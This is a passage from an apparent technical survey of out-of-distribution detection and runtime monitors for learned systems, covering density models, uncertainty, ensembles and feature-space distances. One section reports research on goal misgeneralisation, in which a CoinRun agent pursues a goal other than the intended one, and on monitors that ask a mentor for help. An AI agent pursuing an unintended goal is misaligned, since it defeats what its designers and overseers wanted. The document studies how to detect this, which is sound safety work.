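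On real images, the test worked mainly when it judged several images together. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, it rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten. But a sign reader usually has to judge one sign at a time, and ten unfamiliar signs rarely arrive together. Against CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs, the test rejected only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it gave the CIFAR photographs almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as new faces, so no test that uses only the likelihood can separate the two.

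### Simple images score high

A second explanation is that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues had already noticed this in their 2018 paper, and found that making either set greyer raised its likelihood.

Serrà and colleagues tested this with images of random noise, which they smoothed over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They then measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so a detector based on file size alone would have given almost the same results.

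There is a simple identity behind this, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use to explain the failure. If new images come from a distribution q, then

average of −log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the new images, the lowest average number of bits any model could achieve on them. The KL divergence is the number of extra bits needed when the model was fitted to something else, and only this part reflects unfamiliarity. The table above shows roughly how large each part is. House numbers took 2.057 bits per value with a model trained on house numbers and 2.389 with the CIFAR-10 model, so unfamiliarity added about a third of a bit. The CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits even with the CIFAR-10 model, so the difference in complexity was much larger than the penalty for unfamiliarity.

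The natural fix is to subtract the image's complexity. Serrà and colleagues use the score −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension with the model and 4.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.7. The scores are −1.0 and −0.3, so the house number is now more suspicious. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100 it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736, and with a version of PixelCNN it barely rose, from 0.526 to 0.535.

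Ren, Liu and colleagues arrived at a similar fix while working on DNA sequences in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They wanted a classifier of bacteria to reject sequences from species missing from its training data, which matters because an estimated 60–80% of sequences belong to bacteria nobody has identified. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, a property that unrelated bacteria can share.

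They therefore treat an input as having a background part and a meaningful part, and try to cancel the background. They train one model on the real data and a second on a corrupted copy, typically made by changing 10–20% of the letters or pixel values at random. The corruption destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. If both models capture the background equally well, the log-likelihood from the first minus that from the second is high only when the input contains patterns specific to the real data. For a model trained on clothing and tested on digits, this raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out, the user still has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

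*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) reads both repairs as the same test. Each compares p(x) with a second distribution p₀(x) that stands in for unfamiliar inputs. For Serrà and colleagues, p₀ is the distribution implied by the compressor, 2^(−L) with L as the total number of bits. So each repair contains a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and the guess can be wrong. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared the methods on a VAE trained on clothing, with these AUROCs:

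| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Ratio to background model | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both repairs fixed the failure on digits, but they also reduced detection that had been perfect in another case to little better than chance. An engineer who tested only on digits would have missed this decline.

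### A small error in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation, which assumes that house numbers really have a high density under the distribution that CIFAR-10 came from. They find it more plausible that one could draw from that distribution forever without getting a house number. The true density would then be zero, and the model's high estimate would be wrong.

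A model doesn't have to be very wrong to score unfamiliar images as more likely. In their example, a million familiar images each have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones should have a probability of zero. A model shifts 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images. Each familiar image now has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each unfamiliar one has slightly more, 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶. Yet the average log-likelihood of familiar images has changed only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of generated images still look right. With only 100 unfamiliar images, an error of about 0.01% is enough. A similarly small error may well be enough for smooth images such as house numbers, since far fewer pixel combinations make a smooth image than a textured one.

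They also argue that using the typical set to separate familiar from unfamiliar images is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The single most likely sequence, all heads, is not among them. Replacing any one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. On this view, the typicality test helps only because it happens to correct a known error in the models.

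Complexity fits either account, since it describes which images score high, but not whether they should. The two accounts differ on the true density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption about it is untestable. They do have some evidence that better models exist, because a model also trained to lower the density of chosen unfamiliar images learns to do so while the likelihood of familiar ones stays high. Ordinary training doesn't find that solution. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in all sorts of images. Adding unfamiliar images to the training requires examples of them, which the engineer usually lacks.

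Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score works against every kind of unfamiliar input. For example, rotating each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian around the origin until it lies on the diagonal turns the cloud of samples into a line. Each point keeps its distance from the origin, and therefore its density under the Gaussian, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can do better than chance.

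### Density depends on the coordinates

A perfect model would not settle the matter either, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The same information can be written down in different ways, and the density changes with the way chosen. If z is an invertible function of x, then

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|.

Where the function spreads points apart the density falls, and where it pushes them together the density rises.

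A one-dimensional example shows the consequences. Let x be a brightness between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that dark values are rare. A monitor that rejects the 1% of inputs with the lowest density rejects everything below 0.1. If another camera records x² instead, the density becomes 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, so no value is less likely than any other. If the camera records x⁴, the density is 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is lowest at the bright end, so the monitor would reject the brightest inputs.

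| Brightness x | Density when recording x | when recording x² | when recording x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the third camera, the same 1% rule rejects brightness above about 0.995 and accepts the darkest values as the most normal. The scenes are the same for all three cameras, and all three densities are exactly right. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce practically any ranking of the inputs. The typicality test does not avoid this problem, because with the second camera every input has exactly the average density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives further examples with Gaussian data.

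Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can make a density of zero positive, so if unfamiliar inputs are impossible under the familiar distribution, a perfect model ranks them last in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive. Zhang and colleagues' argument is sound for the ideal case, but it offers little help in practice, because the deep density models engineers use assign some density to every possible image.

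A ratio p(x)/p₀(x) does stay the same under a change of coordinates, since both densities are divided by the same |dz/dx|, but it again requires an explicit guess at p₀. Thresholding the plain density is equivalent to thresholding a ratio with a constant p₀, so it relies on an implicit guess. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. Uniformly distributed pixels look like television static, which few systems need a monitor to detect. Static is also the only type of image that Serrà and colleagues' Glow model separated perfectly from CIFAR-10 by likelihood alone.

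### Diffusion models

Recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise. They can also supply a likelihood, but according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), it has the same limitations as likelihoods from older models. The most recent comparison, in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces. It treats each set in turn as familiar and the other three as unfamiliar, which makes 12 pairs. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, with the familiar set named first.

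| Method | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.480 |
| The same with complexity correction | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.460 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.538 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.462 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.642 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.657 |

The likelihood no longer ranks house numbers above photographs, but its performance is close to chance, and the methods that do well don't use it. One alternative is to add noise to an image, have the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. This can also fail if, for example, all familiar data lie at −1 or +1. Under heavy noise, a point could have come from either value, so the model's best estimate is near 0. It then reconstructs an unfamiliar point at 0 almost perfectly, while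 its reconstructions of familiar points are off by about 1.

DUO also measures how strongly the model's inner features react to small changes in the noisy input. A small change at 0 shifts the balance between −1 and +1 more than it does anywhere else, so the strong reaction marks 0 as unfamiliar. EigenScore uses a related quantity at the model's output. Javid and colleagues chose the layer, the noise levels and the weighting of DUO's two measurements using only familiar images, so DUO doesn't need unfamiliar examples.

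It still performs poorly on some pairs. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, its AUROC was 0.657 for CIFAR-10 photographs and only 0.544 for celebrity faces, on which an older diffusion method reached 0.887. All 12 pairs also test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart, not whether a classifier would have misread the image. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor and EigenScore takes 9.48 seconds, while a car that processes ten frames a second has 0.1 seconds for each. Someone also has to train a diffusion model on the familiar data first, and *Geometry over Density* (2026) reports that detectors of this kind usually need 50,000 to 200,000 images for every new domain.

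## Uncertainty: learned agents that stop and ask for help

An uncertainty monitor computes its score from the network's own output, or from several copies of the network, whereas a density model is a second system that someone has to train and run alongside the first. The score that requires the least computation is one minus the softmax confidence. It often ranks inputs reasonably well, but it can fail completely on inputs far from the training data.

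### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that softmax confidence can approach 1 far from the training data in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's raw value is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If we multiply an input by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each raw value changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising class and the others keeps growing, and that class's softmax confidence approaches 1.

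For example, suppose the raw values of two classes are 0.3t and 0.1t. The confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2t)), which is 55% at t = 1, 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Identical weights are very unlikely in a normally trained network. A common treatment for overconfidence is to divide all the raw values by a constant before the softmax, but this only means that t has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

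Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But the scaling factor needed for high confidence can be small. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they brought the pixels back into the permitted range, nearly all the images still received a confidence above 95%.

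The failure is milder on real images. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of its own classes and 80% on house numbers, and its confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise images and on slightly altered versions of them. Its average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class outweighs the others far from the data. That guarantee doesn't cover near-OOD inputs either.

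### Disagreement and shared doubt

An ensemble is a group of networks that perform the same task. The members usually have the same design and training data, but start from different random weights and receive the examples in a different order. Training pushes them towards the same answers on the training data, but they may disagree on other inputs. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a random selection of neurons, runs the input through the rest, and repeats with other selections, so each pass acts like a slightly different member.

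The average of the members' outputs doesn't show whether they agree. Suppose each of four members gives a probability p that a speed-limit sign reads 80 rather than 60. The entropy of p, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the members' average probability minus the average of their individual entropies.

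| Four members' probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the first row, the members give conflicting answers with high confidence, which suggests that the training data didn't settle the question. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. In the second row, every member splits its probability among different readings of the sign, perhaps because mud covers the first digit. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training examples of muddy signs wouldn't remove it.

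A monitor for unfamiliar inputs should react only to the first row, but a monitor for errors should also react to the second, since choosing between 60 and 80 is a guess in both. If the sign in the third row actually reads 60, no score based on these outputs will raise an alarm.

### The cooling controller

An early industrial system used uncertainty to reject individual actions. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a controller that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used to run the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discarded actions in which it had low confidence and picked the most efficient of the rest. A local control system then checked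 the chosen action against its own limits.

If the controller violated a safety constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return the plant to its conventional rules at any time. Over nine months, energy savings rose from 12% to about 30%, even though the developers had confined the controller to a narrow operating range for safety.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tried a similar algorithm at two commercial sites and described it in detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. An ensemble of models predicts every quantity that has a limit, such as a water temperature. For each of about 100,000 candidate actions, the controller takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the models' predictions. It keeps the action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where u is the limit and α sets how cautious the controller is.

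Suppose the water must stay at or below 10 °C and α is 2. An action with a mean prediction of 9.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 passes, because 9.2 + 0.6 = 9.8. An action with a mean of 8.8 °C and a standard deviation of 0.8 fails, because 8.8 + 1.6 = 10.4, although its expected temperature is lower. If no action is safe, the learned controller returns control to the conventional one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The two sites used 9% and 13% less energy than under conventional control.

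False alarms do little harm here, because the fallback can run the plant indefinitely and only wastes some energy. The predictions were a larger problem. The conventional controller had used the same settings again and again, so networks trained on its records often predicted from the state of the plant alone, regardless of the proposed action. If every member of an ensemble learns this shortcut, their agreement is no evidence that an action is safe. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected from engineering knowledge and past data.

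### Calling for help before a catastrophe

The cooling controller uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that takes a series of actions) learns to collect as much reward as possible. Mistakes can build up because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied whether agents could avoid a familiar danger in new places.

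The first experiments used five-by-five grids that each contained a goal and one cell of lava. Stepping into the lava was a catastrophe, while running out of time was acceptable. A standard agent still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others. Averaging nine independently trained networks reduced these catastrophes, as did adding a blocker, a classifier trained on labelled examples to identify actions that lead straight into lava. If the blocker rejected an action, the agent tried its next best one. If the blocker rejected every action, the attempt ended. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker rejected safe actions.

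Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) in which a character must get from the far left to a coin on the far right. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents. Combining the agents' choices barely reduced the catastrophes, and agents with dropout did worse than the ordinary agent. The researchers suspect that the cause is the delay between action and consequence. On the grid, the catastrophe comes right after the wrong step, but in CoinRun the character jumps, can't change course enough in mid-air to avoid the lava, and lands in it a few steps later.

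They also tested whether the ensemble could signal when to call a human. Each agent has a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The alarm score was a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' estimates. For agents trained on ten levels and tested on 1,000 new ones, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when agents had trained on more levels. So the alarm worked best when the character was probably already in the air, too late for a human to prevent the fall. The experiment measured only the predictions, and no human intervened.

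### A mentor and a misplaced coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun to study an agent that had learned the wrong goal. In its training levels the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that ran right collected every reward. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and continued to the wall. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still moves through the level skilfully but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

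A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor and chose the next action whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Trinh and colleagues compared monitors at equal help budgets, meaning the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities, such as the highest probability or the entropy. All five did better than never asking for help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. The change also had little effect on these scores. A threshold that flagged 20% of steps in the training levels flagged close to 20% in the test levels.

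The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and uses an input's distance from that point as the score. It barely improved on the action probabilities when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels, but did clearly better when applied to the agent's inner activations. However, asking for help at random with the same budget matched the activation-based version and significantly outperformed the action probabilities.

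Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some of them come before the agent has passed the coin. This works in a game where the mentor can help at many moments. If a danger could be prevented only at one step, an agent that asked at random on 10% of steps would fail to ask at that step nine times out of ten.

To find out how much better a monitor could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors on the test levels themselves, which real developers usually can't do. The first, which received the screen image, requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it wasn't. The second, which received only the agent's internal activations, requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without, often near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Both led to better results than the mentor playing alone.

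Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's activations don't represent the coin, since the agent could earn every training reward without recognising it. A monitor that reads only those activations therefore can't detect that the coin has moved. Similarly, the late layers of Audi's waypoint network kept little information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments with grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), the monitor also decides when to take control back from the expert, which is again a program. Each step under the expert's control reduces the reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control earns about zero reward. The benchmark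 combines the results for several values of α into one score.

The developer must choose a threshold without access to the expert or the test levels. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the test on the training levels. They trained a weaker agent on a few levels, had the fully trained agent act as the expert, and picked the threshold that gave the best result. The simulation is only realistic if the weaker agent does about as badly as the real agent will in the test, so the developer needs a rough idea of the real agent's test performance in advance.

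None of the 23 methods compared came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Scores from the agent's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in the coin levels does not hold generally.

Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments. Replacing the monitor with one trained on the test conditions substantially improved results in ten environments, which suggests that better signals would help more than better thresholds. In 15 of the 19 environments, monitors trained this way did better when they received the raw scene than when they received only the agent's activations and outputs.

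### Robots and calibrated alarms

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that combines novelty with uncertainty for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A monitor that relies on novelty alone can stop a robot too often. The paper's block-sorting robot succeeded in 89% of runs under training conditions, and still succeeded in 57% when the block sizes changed or the target boxes moved. One older novelty score flagged an average of 76% of successful runs across five tasks.

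FIPER raises an alarm only if, over a short window of time, the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's plans are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity by comparing the outputs of a network with fixed random weights to those of a second network trained to reproduce them on familiar scenes. The two networks' outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes.

FIPER measures uncertainty by having the robot's control network generate many plans for the same scene, then calculating the entropy of the planned hand positions. Suppose 16 of 32 plans go left around an obstacle and 16 go right. The positions have a large variance, but their entropy is only 1 bit because they form two tight groups, and either route may be fine. If the 32 plans are scattered over 32 different places, the entropy is 5 bits.

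Two of the thresholds that Römer and colleagues tried come from conformal calibration, which sets a threshold by counting held-out scores. The simpler one uses the highest score from each run. With 50 successful runs and a target false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of these scores, and a new successful run from the same source triggers an alarm with probability 5/51, or 9.8%.

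The researchers had only ten calibration runs for each of the two tasks with physical robots. Setting the threshold at the highest of ten scores still leaves a false alarm probability of 1/11, or 9.1%, so no threshold taken from those scores can guarantee a lower one. The table gives averages over the five tasks and over targets from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures caught (recall) | False alarm rate |
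|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores high | conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores high | varying, without a guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Either score high | conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |

The two conformal thresholds in the first two rows gave false alarm rates of 13% and 16%, although the average target was 5.5%. These rates don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption and note that developers often make it. Most of the test runs, including every run on the physical robots, broke this assumption because the researchers had deliberately changed the objects or their positions. The researchers also reused the calibration runs to train the novelty detector, so the strict guarantee doesn't apply.

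So the guarantee no longer holds under the changes the monitor is supposed to detect, and it never covered missed failures. The version that caught 91% of failures had no guarantee and stopped about a third of successful runs. Its correct alarms came, on average, at 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 45% or later for the conformal versions in the first two rows.

Some changes aren't visible at the start of a run. In one task, the robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape. When the researchers twisted the rope around its own axis beforehand, it looked normal in the first images and only sprang back after the robot had laid down one end.

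### Members that err together

The main objection to ensembles is that members with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes. For example, the cooling networks could all ignore the proposed action. Ensembles of guard models, which classify conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe, have also failed.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested how much information the disagreement between image classifiers adds to their individual uncertainty. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts, the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between them. As earlier studies had found, the variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for both. The disagreement therefore added little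 information about the shift. A single larger network could also match the ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

Abe and colleagues still found that an ensemble does better than its individual members, so it remains a convenient way to improve a monitor. Their shifted images belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the results don't show how ensembles respond to new classes. A classifier outputs probabilities, whereas a value function or a cooling model may output a single number with no indication of uncertainty. The spread between ensemble members can then provide that indication, which may explain why it helped predict falls into lava in the study by Kenton and colleagues.

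*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement among ensemble members is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Where the training objective fully determines a network's output, the members converge on the same answer, and their disagreement understates the uncertainty. Where it doesn't, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights.

Suppose each member of an ensemble is a linear cooling model with an input for a valve that always read zero during training. Training never changes the weight on that input, so each member keeps its random starting value. When the valve first moves, the members disagree, and doubling the scale of the starting weights would double the spread. The spread still grows with the valve's movement, so it can rank inputs by unfamiliarity. But a rule such as μ + ασ ≤ u adds a multiple of the spread to a temperature,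 so its caution would depend on the scale chosen for the starting weights. It is worse for a monitor if the members converge on the same prediction, because no threshold on the spread can then detect that the input is unfamiliar.

Disagreement may also shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) considers ensembles whose members are themselves averages of many models. As each member averages more models, the members' predictions move closer together, and in the limit their disagreement falls to zero. With 100 independent models in each average, the members vary only a tenth as much as single models do. If a large network behaves internally like such an average, several such networks could agree closely even on inputs that none of them had learned to handle.

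## Feature-space distances: how far an input lies from known examples

A single network or a whole ensemble can give a confident output for an input that produces unusual values in earlier layers. A distance monitor treats the values from a late layer, usually the last one before the output, as the coordinates of a point in feature space, and its score is the distance from that point to the training examples. A box monitor uses the same values but only checks whether each one is within its range.

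### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures an input's deviation in each direction relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied it to the features of trained classifiers, and others have since applied it to language-model activations and records of agents' actions.

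The method first averages the feature vectors z of the training images in each class c, which gives a class mean μ_c. It then computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, by averaging (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over all training images, where μ is the mean of the image's own class. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean,

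s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. A point two units from the class mean along the first axis scores 2²/4 = 1, and a point two units from it along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. Both points have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four.

Correlation affects the score in the same way. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, a deviation of (1, 1) scores about 1, while (1, −1) scores 20 because the two features rarely move in opposite directions. The second point lies in one of the corners that a box includes even though they contain no known examples.

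Sharing one covariance matrix between the classes reduces the data needed from each class. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features in its last layer before the output, but ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer points than dimensions has no inverse, so the distance formula could not use a separate matrix for each class.

The shared matrix also connects the distance to the softmax. If every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given z has exactly the form that a softmax layer computes, because the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for all classes and cancels out. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, which grows as z moves far out in any direction, so it retains the information about distant inputs that the softmax loses.

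Lee and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs on images of house numbers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. A threshold on softmax confidence rejected 32% of the house numbers, and one on the plain Mahalanobis distance rejected 55%. They raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96% by combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each image beforehand to bring it closer to its nearest class.

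### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cloud. Suppose a type of road sign has an old and a new design, whose training examples lie at −3 and +3 on some feature. The class mean is 0, so a new input at 0 gets the lowest possible score, although it is 3 units from every training example. Real features can also violate the assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test for Gaussian distributions on a network's features, and every class failed.

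One monitor measures the distance to actual training examples. It scales the feature vector of every training image to length 1 and stores the result. For a new input, it scales the feature vector in the same way, computes the distance to each stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score.

With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image would make everything close to it look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. But with k as large as 50, a rare sign with only 30 training images may always look unfamiliar, because it doesn't have 50 neighbours of its own kind.

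They compared the two distances on the same CIFAR-10 network and five unfamiliar sets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, the nearest-neighbour monitor let through 29% of unfamiliar images on average and the Mahalanobis monitor 38%. But the Mahalanobis monitor did better on three of the five sets, including house numbers, of which it let through 9% and the nearest-neighbour monitor 28%. Two sets raised its average, including photographs of scenes, of which it let through 84%.

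The nearest-neighbour method also needs more memory. For ResNet-50 and the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, the stored vectors take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the class means and the covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues note that modern search software can still find the neighbours in milliseconds.

### Subtracting what the classes share

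In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why the Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD images. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the unfamiliar images were farther from the class means than the familiar ones. In the remaining directions, the two sets were about equally far from the means, but those directions still contributed much of the total distance.

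Adding up distances over many directions can hide an unfamiliar input. Suppose there are 500 independent directions and the input is unusual in only one, where it lies four standard deviations from the nearest class mean. For familiar inputs with Gaussian features, each direction adds 1 to the score on average, so the total is about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. The unusual direction adds 16 instead of 1, and that difference of 15 is hard to distinguish from the normal variation.

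Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class. It subtracts the distance to this overall Gaussian from the distance to each class and takes the minimum:

s(x) = min over c of [MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)].

The class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are almost the same in directions where the classes don't differ, so their contributions cancel. The overall Gaussian is wider in directions where the classes do differ, so less is subtracted. Some of the same researchers had used this idea in their background model for bacterial DNA.

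Using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR pair and from 0.53 to 0.69 on bacterial DNA. On the DNA, the plain distance's AUROC had reached 0.66 early in training and then fell, even as the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, so training that improves a classifier can make it less useful as a monitor. The relative distance does not always help. With a large pretrained vision network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.94 and the relative one 0.93.

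### The OpenOOD benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare when each paper uses its own networks and test sets. *OpenOOD*, a public benchmark released in 2022, standardizes both. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 40 methods and to ImageNet.

For each familiar set, the benchmark gives the same trained classifier to every method that works on a finished classifier. It also fixes the unfamiliar test sets and removes some images that show familiar classes. Developers may tune their methods on a separate set of unfamiliar images whose categories don't occur in the test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that earlier papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, had tuned on samples from the test sets.

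The original *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD sets as having new classes but a similar style, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images are small photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found this distinction hard to draw, so they grouped the sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

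The table gives some of their AUROCs from 2023. ASH deletes most of a late layer's activations and computes the output from the rest.

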